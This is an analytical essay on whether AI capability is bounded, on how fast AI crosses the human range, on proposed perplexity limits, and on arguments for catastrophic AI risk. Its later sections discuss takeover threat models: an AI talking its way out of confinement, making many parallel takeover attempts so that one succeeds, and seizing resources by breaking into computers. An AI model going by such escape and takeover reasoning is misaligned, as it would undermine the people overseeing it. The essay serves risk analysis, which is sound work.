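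Another possibility is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, which average out to near the human level. Alexander was surprised that the average so often falls within the human range. A reader suggested that this is because people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance, and so don't, for example, test a person against a spreadsheet.

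Alexander's boldest suggestion was that Yudkowsky's line has the wrong spacing. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on some scale of intelligence, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI gains four points a year, it will match the chimpanzee after 5 years, the village idiot after 12.5 and Einstein after 50, spending three quarters of that time between the village idiot and Einstein. This spacing also worried Alexander, because if evolution raised intelligence that far above a chimpanzee's in a few million years, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists, just as engineers who can build a hydrogen bomb can make a bigger one by adding more hydrogen.

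Since 2019, AI has crossed much of the human range faster than it did in chess or Go. In 2019, David Saxton and colleagues at DeepMind tested a neural network on questions from British mathematics exams for 16-year-olds, and it got 14 out of 40, roughly a grade E. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode placed near the middle of the field in programming contests. In 2023, Philipp Schoenegger and Peter Park found that GPT-4's forecasts of world events were no better than answering 50% to every question.

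| Activity | Lower human level or below | Near or at the level of the best humans | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1967: Mac Hack plays like a weak club player | 1997: Deep Blue beats Kasparov | 30 |
| Go | 1997: a program beats a child with a large head start | 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | 19 |
| Mathematics | 2019: grade E on a school exam | 2025: gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 6 |
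| Programming contests | 2022: middle of the field | 2024: OpenAI's o3 has a rating that only about 200 people exceed | 2 |
| Forecasting | 2023: no better than always answering 50% | 2026: statistical tie with professionals | 3 |

These periods aren't strictly comparable, because the machines started at different levels. AlphaCode was already average among people who enter programming contests, for example, while the network that Saxton tested performed poorly by school standards. The Olympiad is also a contest for teenagers. Even so, two to six years is much less than 30, though far longer than a day. AI then moved beyond the Olympiad very quickly. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came only 16 months after the gold-medal results of July 2025.

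### Whether the prediction failed

In 2023 a LessWrong forum member asked whether the diagram had already led to a false prediction. The questioner supposed that GPT-2, from February 2019, was roughly at a chimpanzee's level and that GPT-4, from March 2023, was above the village idiot's. If the distance from village idiot to Einstein is tiny by comparison, AI should have reached Einstein's level within about another year, which the questioner thought very unlikely.

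If we count the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as reaching Einstein's level in mathematics, AI took three years and eight months to get there from GPT-4, rather than less than a year. Going from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took four years and one month. So on these rough labels, AI took almost the same time in mathematics to cover the two distances that Yudkowsky drew as very unequal.

Others on the forum replied that language models aren't on the line. GPT-4 could write in dozens of languages but made mistakes that no adult would make. It also couldn't do physical tasks, which are much of what a village idiot uses a brain for. In an interview that spring, Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 was staying "in a weird, near-human space" for longer than he had pictured.

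The argument resumed in 2025, when someone wrote online that the biggest lesson of recent years was that the diagram had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024, and that the stretch in question was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history (7% is about five years).

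One LessWrong member called the diagram the most obvious example of Yudkowsky being badly wrong about AI. Another was puzzled, because the 2008 essay was about how much room there is above humans, and nothing since then had provided evidence about that. The first member conceded the point. Yudkowsky then joined the discussion to clarify that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from what looked like the village idiot's level to what looked like Einstein's, and that he hadn't been talking about the space above Einstein.

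His clarification makes clear what he was conceding, but how badly the forecast failed depends on the comparison. As Alexander put it, AI might have crossed the range in a day, and some people who worked with Yudkowsky remember expecting days, weeks or months. The forecast clearly failed by that standard, since the crossing took several years. But several years is short compared with the decades of AI research that came before, which makes the forecast look roughly right. The diagram doesn't show which comparison to use, because it gives an order and a rough impression of distance but no units.

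A testable forecast would have to name a task, two levels of performance and a length of time. For example, it could say that AI will go from the median adult's score on a certain test to the best human score in less than a tenth of the time it took to reach the median. But years are a poor measure of effort. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2. If developers had kept their spending constant, AI might have taken far longer to make the same progress.

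Some of Yudkowsky's defenders explain the delay in a way that is consistent with his diagram. Language models learn by imitating text that people wrote. The internet has plenty of writing by ordinary people but much less by anyone like Einstein, so imitation may take a model quickly to an average level and then help less. On this account, the crossing was slow because of how these models learn, and a machine that learned differently could still cross the range very quickly. A critic replied that broad measures of progress had kept rising steadily, with no sign of a slowdown near the average human. The explanation may still be right about imitation, since developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever works.

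### When each gain produces the next

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This definition requires a scale of intelligence on which distances can be compared, and Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that one exists.

Chalmers's argument that AI will reach that level develops Good's idea of machines that design better machines. Intelligence rises far over a sequence of such machines only if the gains don't fade, so Chalmers assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it can design a machine at least 10% more intelligent than itself.

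The table compares this with two ways the gains might shrink. The first machine has an intelligence of 1, and the first gain in every column is 10%.

| Steps | 10% every time | 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving | 10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on, dividing 10% by the step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.100 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.206 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.213 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.214 | 1.56 |

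With a constant gain, the fiftieth machine is 117 times as intelligent as the first. If each gain is half the one before, no machine gets much past 1.21 times the starting level. In the last column, intelligence has no ceiling, but reaching ten times the starting level would take about six billion steps. So proving that intelligence has no upper limit wouldn't show that it will rise quickly.

Faster machines don't remove the difficulty. In one of Chalmers's examples, each machine takes two years of its own time to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. To an outside observer, the first design takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. Chalmers points out that the laws of physics would eventually stop this. Even without that limit, if each gain in intelligence were half the previous one, infinitely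 many generations would end with a machine only 21% more intelligent than the first.

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference between their minds may be fairly small, but Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This suggests that a small gain in intelligence can have a very large effect at one point on the scale, but not that each of fifty successive gains would have such an effect.

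The gaps between species provide even less evidence, because evolution produced chimpanzees and humans without using the intelligence of either. The series from cat to human contains no example of a mind building a better one, so it can't show whether a machine's gains would stay at 10% or halve.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of Chalmers, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the case for machines soon becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". According to a *Summary* of the paper, he thinks a prediction of such rapid growth over a long period is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence.

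He also argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Bottlenecks could slow AI research as well. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half spent writing code and half spent waiting for experiments to finish. An AI that writes code ten times faster would cut the project to 55 days, and even an infinitely fast one couldn't get it below 50.

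The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* gives his argument from hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, but nothing suggests that they did.

It is hard to say what "33 million times more intelligent" would mean without a unit of intelligence, but the argument holds up in chess, which has a scale for playing strength. By a common rule of thumb, doubling a chess program's speed adds about 60 Elo points. A 33-million-fold speedup is about 25 doublings, so it would add about 1,500 Elo points. If one of two evenly matched programs gained that much, it would score about 5,600 points for each point its opponent scored. That 5,600-fold improvement is enormous, but it is still thousands of times smaller than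 the improvement in the hardware.

The best reply to Thorstad is that progress can speed up even while ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of an AI's research ability takes three times as much work as the one before, but each doubling also lets the AI do four times as much work a month, because it is better at research and cheaper to run. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second will take 9 and the third just under 7. If each doubling instead lets the AI do only twice as much work a month, the doublings will take 12, 18 and 27 months. These numbers are invented, but they show that whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly the supply of research grows, as well as on how much harder ideas get to find.

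The number of human researchers grows slowly, whereas an AI company can run more copies of its model whenever it has the computers. In the discussion of *rebooting the singularity*, a critic objects that two copies of the same model are not like two researchers, who bring different ideas and training. The critic adds that models need exponentially more computing for steady gains in accuracy. Both objections may be true of today's models, but progress could still accelerate because a single copy can also become better, as the forecasting models in the table did within three years.

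Growth can also accelerate for a time and then slow. The world's population grew at an increasing rate for most of the period from 1800 to the 1960s, and its growth has slowed since. Thorstad's objections are strongest against acceleration that continues through many orders of magnitude. They barely weaken the modest conclusion, since AI could exceed the best humans in nearly every task after a few more years of ordinary progress.

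### A possible unit for intelligence

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure of AI progress that has units. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that most abilities of modern AI come from training a model to predict text, so developers should track how well it predicts. He recommends measuring this with perplexity.

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Researchers calculate its perplexity from the probability *p* it assigned to each token that actually came next.

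log-perplexity = the average of −ln *p* over all tokens

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. Its log-perplexity is about 1.04 and its perplexity is about 2.8, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

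OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability the models assigned to the right token rose from about 37% to about 45%. Over the same period, the models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and then to open problems in mathematics.

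Log-perplexity has recently started falling much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. Falling from 0.8 to 0.7 would take about eight months at the recent rate and four and a half years at the earlier one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions Toby Ord's worry that the acceleration comes from the way OpenAI measured log-perplexity. OpenAI tested the models on code, and developers have trained recent models more heavily on code.

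Pachocki wants AI developers to agree on a level of perplexity that none will pass until they can better understand and monitor their models. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a week after Pachocki proposed this, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards required before each increase.

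Perplexity is a poor guide to how far AI is above humans, because language models passed us on this scale when people were still far better at most intellectual work. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* covers models released before ChatGPT. A mathematician can prove a theorem without being good at guessing the next word of someone else's proof. The often-quoted figure of 12 for human perplexity is also unreliable, because it came from asking people to rate sentences and then extrapolating from much weaker models.

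A given drop in log-perplexity also doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in capability. Some text is unpredictable for any reader, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, much as chess has a ceiling. If the floor is 0.6, a model that goes from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.3, the same improvement removes only a fifth. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

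A model with lower perplexity can even give worse answers. Suppose one model always gives the right answer a probability of 51%, so it always ranks that answer first and has a perplexity of about 1.96. A second model gives the right answer a probability of 99% nine times out of ten, but the tenth time it gives the right answer 40% and a wrong answer 60%. The second model makes more mistakes, yet its perplexity is only about 1.11 because it is so confident when it is right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one.

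*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that comparing models from different companies is harder still, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models both give the next word a probability of 25%. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each 50%, its perplexity is 2, though it predicted the word no better. Researchers can correct for this by measuring perplexity per character.

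Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. It covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. He argued that companies could game the measure, and that a limit on the first stage would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

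OpenAI's models show how much the second stage matters. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same perplexity but score 127 and 149 on a capability index, and attributes most of the difference to reinforcement learning. This resembles the case Grace thought would be strange, in which developers have a good design that isn't yet working properly. GPT-4o had already learned much of what o3 needed, and OpenAI got far more capability from it within a year.

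Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would still allow. He studied 19 models with publicly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The best of these models improved by 13.3 points a year on the index, and models with the same perplexity still improved by 6.9 points a year. He isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models. If it does, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, and in a little over three years models could still improve as much as they did from GPT-4o to o3.

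## Whether the case for catastrophic risk needs unbounded capability

A superintelligence could not have literally unbounded capability, since some things are beyond any machine. Someone who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe can accept this and still be afraid, because an AI could overpower people if it were better at attacking than they were at defending, whatever its other limits.

### Getting past human defences

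According to the threshold argument, an AI system needs only enough capability to defeat human defences to pose a catastrophic risk. Suppose we could measure capability on a single scale, and human defences would fail against any hostile system above 50. A ceiling of 1,000 would then leave people in as much danger as no ceiling, and only a ceiling of 50 or lower would protect them. These numbers are invented, and a real threshold would rise if people made their computers and laboratories more secure, and fall if they let AI run more of them.

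The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, argues in this way. MIRI's *The Problem* claims that there is no ceiling at the human level, which is a much weaker claim than that there is no ceiling at all. One reason it gives is that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. It suggests thinking of a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant human scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed and so do nearly 200 years of thinking every week.

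These scientists have human minds, so the example assumes only what Vinge called weak superhumanity. People could in principle understand everything the scientists did and still lose to them. The threshold argument therefore also doesn't depend on the conclusion that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible to humans.

MIRI concedes that a mind that thought 10,000 times faster wouldn't advance technology 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time. But it expects such a mind to need fewer experiments. Engineers who design space probes can similarly rarely test them in space, so they plan carefully and run simulations instead.

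MIRI adds that a superintelligence could prepare many ways of taking over at once, and only one would have to work. If it made 20 independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 88%. If it made them one at a time and people shut it down after the first failure, the chance would stay at 10%. So the risk depends heavily on whether people would notice a failed attempt and could still act on it.

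MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon. Besides claims about capability, their estimate depends on the claims that developers can't reliably give an AI the goals they intend and that an AI with other goals would seek resources and control. Whether a system's capability has a limit doesn't determine whether those two claims are true of it.

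A threshold also matters only if AI reaches it. In *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* (2025), a page from the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is unclear whether any large obstacles remain. They recall that for decades computers could hardly tell a picture of a cat from one of a car, until the neural network AlexNet did far better than its rivals in 2012. If obstacles remain, they expect researchers to overcome them. Their examples are all obstacles that researchers overcame, so they can't show how often researchers fail. The examples are also a poor guide to how long the next obstacle would take to overcome, since 19 years passed between Deep Blue's victory and AlphaGo's.

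### What people have done with human brains

People who doubt these predictions often reply that intelligence isn't magic. The blogger Expertium agrees in *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* (2025), but argues that many things seem like magic without coming close to breaking any law of physics. The FBI negotiator Chris Voss once persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender, using only a telephone. The drug trafficker Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo, ran his business from prison. The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew a panorama of New York nearly six metres long after 20 minutes in a helicopter. Expertium argues that if people can do such things, a superintelligence might well talk its way out of confinement.

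Readers on the forum LessWrong pointed out that things other than intelligence explain some of these feats. Guzmán's associates brought him suitcases of cash to bribe the guards, and his brother ran the business while he was in prison. Bank robbers surrounded by police usually have good reasons to surrender. Anyone with a camera can record the skyline that Wiltshire remembered.

One reader suggested Sergey Nechayev, a nineteenth-century Russian revolutionary, as a better example. Nechayev won over his prison guards by talking to them and contacted a terrorist group outside. The reader added that he stayed in prison only because the group was planning to assassinate the tsar and didn't want an escape to interfere. So Nechayev persuaded his guards without money, but he still needed allies to get out.

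These cases show that a few people can do things most of us would have thought impossible, which is a reason to distrust our first guesses about what a machine couldn't do. They don't show that one mind could have all these talents. Another reader thought an AI might have them all and could then run thousands of copies of itself. That would be a much greater change than any single talent, but the evidence for it has to come from the record of AI rather than from Expertium's human examples.

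### Intelligence and power

MIRI expects a superintelligence to defeat us the way a modern army would defeat an eleventh-century one, with better technology. But soldiers in both armies have equally good brains, so the comparison also suggests that power depends on much more than intelligence.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. They attribute human power to tools rather than raw intelligence, and they distinguish an AI system's skill from its power. They also expect that where mistakes would be dangerous, people will adopt AI decades after it becomes good enough, because institutions and regulations change slowly. For example, a program that diagnosed illnesses better than any doctor couldn't treat anyone until a hospital agreed to use it.

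This delay limits what people will hand over to AI, but it gives less protection against an AI that takes what it needs, since one that broke into the hospital's computers wouldn't wait for approval.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions how much power intelligence gives on its own. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the oceans. She also points out that elephants don't rule gnats, despite being more intelligent. Among people living at the same time, she argues, greater intelligence brings little extra power. By one rough estimate, people with an IQ of 130 earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

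She also thinks people confuse what a person can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his speed of thought. An AI somewhat more intelligent than von Neumann would presumably have helped too, but it wouldn't have built a bomb alone.

MIRI's nation of scientists is a different case, because it does far more thinking in total. If it has 100,000 members, then at 10,000 times normal speed they would do as much thinking as a billion people. If the Manhattan Project took 300,000 person-years of work, they could do as many years of thinking in under three hours. But most of the project's workers built and ran factories, and thinking alone could not have finished that work in a few hours.

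Grace and MIRI can therefore both be right. Grace accepts that AI systems as capable as a million human civilisations could probably take over, and doubts only that a few systems slightly better than us could. She adds that an AI would have to overpower people who have AI tools of their own. The dispute is about how much AI there will be, how soon, and on whose side, so a ceiling on capability far above the human level would hardly affect it.

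### Chess without a rook

Chess games in which the stronger player starts without a piece give a rough measure of how far skill can make up for missing resources. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses such games to argue that superintelligence is not omnipotence. It puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 rating points. Without its queen, AlphaZero should then play at about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it easily. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero would score about three points in 1,000 games.

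Nobody seems to have tried this with AlphaZero, but developers have trained and tuned versions of a similar program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that one version started every game without a knight and beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses.

The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run these programs, writes in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, won only one of 16 fast games against a Leela without a knight. Other top-50 players had done worse, scoring 4% in 80 games without winning any. Nakamura then lost to a Leela without a rook, as Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. However, he drew a match of even faster games in which Leela had no queen.

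Slower games are a harder test for the program. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes games in which 17 people, with an average rating of 2166, each had at least 90 minutes against Leela playing without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a later contest in which Leela played without its queen and its opponents without only a knight. Of the several grandmasters who tried, only Jeffery Xiong came out ahead.

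| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time for each player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 15 out of 18 |
| A knight | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 14 out of 16 |
| A rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5 out of 14 |
| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22 out of 31 |
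| A queen, against an opponent without a knight | Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14 out of 34 |

Leela avoids even exchanges because having 8 points' worth of pieces against 9 is better than having 4 against 5. It keeps the pieces on the board and the position complicated until the human makes a mistake. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela when it played without a rook unless a standard chess program rated their play at least 97% accurate.

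The prediction about AlphaZero was far too low for fast games. Leela's developers say a person now needs to be nearly as strong as an international master, the title below grandmaster, just to break even in fast games against Leela without a queen. The prediction may still be right for slow games. Without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of about 2900 in fast games against top grandmasters, but only about 2300 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Time to think is also a resource, worth hundreds of rating points to the human side.

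There is a limit to how well chess can be played, but Nakamura still lost to the program Leela when it played without a rook. Extra material did help, and a large enough advantage let Xiong win. How much of a disadvantage intelligence can overcome depends on the resources each side has and on how quickly people must respond. We can badly misjudge this in advance, and adding up the values of the pieces, for example, gave the wrong prediction for Leela's games.

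Chess games with missing pieces are an imperfect comparison for real conflicts, partly because they allow so much more practice. By December 2025, the Leela programs had played more than a million of these games, and their developers could keep adjusting the programs. An AI that wanted to take over the world couldn't rehearse the whole attempt, though it could practise parts of it, such as persuading individuals.

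In a real conflict, people also have options that the rules of chess forbid, such as asking for help, refusing to play or switching the machine off. Even a weak player with an extra rook would easily beat Leela by copying the moves of another strong program, which is what Grace means when she says people will have AI tools. An AI also has more options outside chess. It can't get back a missing rook, but if it started with little money, it could earn or steal more and spend it on computers.

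A comment on the forecast about AlphaZero suggests that skill matters more in richer games. Anyone can draw with a perfect tic-tac-toe player, but nobody can compete with the best chess or Go programs. If the pattern continues, intelligence should matter even more in the real world. But chance and chaos also matter more there than in chess, so the pattern may not continue.

### Whether such a machine is coming

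None of this shows that anyone will build a superintelligence. The computer scientist Cal Newport makes this complaint about Yudkowsky in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* (2025). He imagines a scientist who gives an hour-long talk on how to build fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*. The audience would want to know why anyone expected to clone one. Newport thinks that people who had spent years asking what would happen if superintelligence arrived slipped into assuming, after ChatGPT, that it would arrive.

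He is right that the threshold argument can't show that AI will reach the threshold, but his evidence is out of date. In 2025 he wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond simple demonstrations. A year later, a mathematician used AI models to prove the Riemann hypothesis in code that a computer could check. A safety researcher also replied that it would be sensible to discuss the fences if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a *Tyrannosaurus* and even the sceptics among them expected one in about 15 years.

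Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended goals. The evaluation organisation METR assessed this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR also wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the main protection will weaken as the models improve, even if they remain far below any ceiling on capability.

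### Danger without superintelligence

AI could also help cause a catastrophe without exceeding people in general intelligence. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, uses "savant" for software that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few areas, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He worries most that malicious people will use savants to design dangerous microbes.

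Sotos argues that the danger depends mostly on what a mind controls. Joseph Stalin wasn't superintelligent, but he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, which killed about a million people in 1937 and 1938. Sotos writes that the same brain couldn't have done so in Switzerland. A superintelligence with no connection to the outside world would be harmless, and a newly connected one would at first have only the weapons and machines people had already built.

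He supports this with a calculation. Suppose *N* people each have a probability *P* of ending civilisation in any year, independently of one another. The median time until one of them does so is

median years = ln 0.5 / (*N* × ln(1 − *P*))

With 3,000 people and a one-in-a-million chance each, the median is 231 years. A superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one of these people would shorten it by 28 days. With 30,000 people, the median is 23 years, and the superintelligence would shorten it by less than seven hours.

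A hostile superintelligence would probably be much more dangerous than one person. Sotos considers one with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which is equivalent to adding about 50,000 people who might end it. He finds this reassuring because he expects the world to have 50,000 such people before it has such a machine. But in a world with only 3,000 of them, the machine would cut the median time before civilisation ends from 231 years to about 13. Under his formula, superintelligence is therefore unimportant only if people are already extremely dangerous. He makes a better case that savants are a serious separate risk, which doesn't depend on a gap between levels of intelligence.

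### Which claims depend on the gap argument

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes a case for catastrophic risk that barely uses the gap argument. He considers AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, and that also make plans and understand what they would gain from power over people. He then asks whether developers would build such systems, whether some of the systems would seek power in ways nobody intended, and whether people would fail to stop them. He first put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in 2022.

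Carlsmith calls the comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can influence how they build AI.

| Claim about risk | Does it need the gap argument? |
|---|---|
| AI can greatly surpass people | No, the speed of computers and AI's record so far also support it |
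| People couldn't predict exactly how a superintelligence would act against them | No, this is already true of a better chess player |
| An AI could overpower humanity | No, it would only have to exceed human defences |
| An AI would try to do so | No, this depends on its goals |
| People could cause a catastrophe with narrow AI | No |
| A machine one level above us would control us as we control chimpanzees | Yes, it assumes that the next gap will bring a similar gain in power |
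| No defence could ever work against a superintelligence | Yes, in practice, since people usually infer it from how far above us the machine would be |

The last claim has the most influence on what people do, because anyone who believes it will see little point in securing laboratories, power grids or weapons against AI. Sotos replies that even a brilliant plan may need things that don't exist yet, such as billions of doses of a virus or transmitters all over the world. An AI would have to wait for these however intelligent it was, and people could use that time to stop it.
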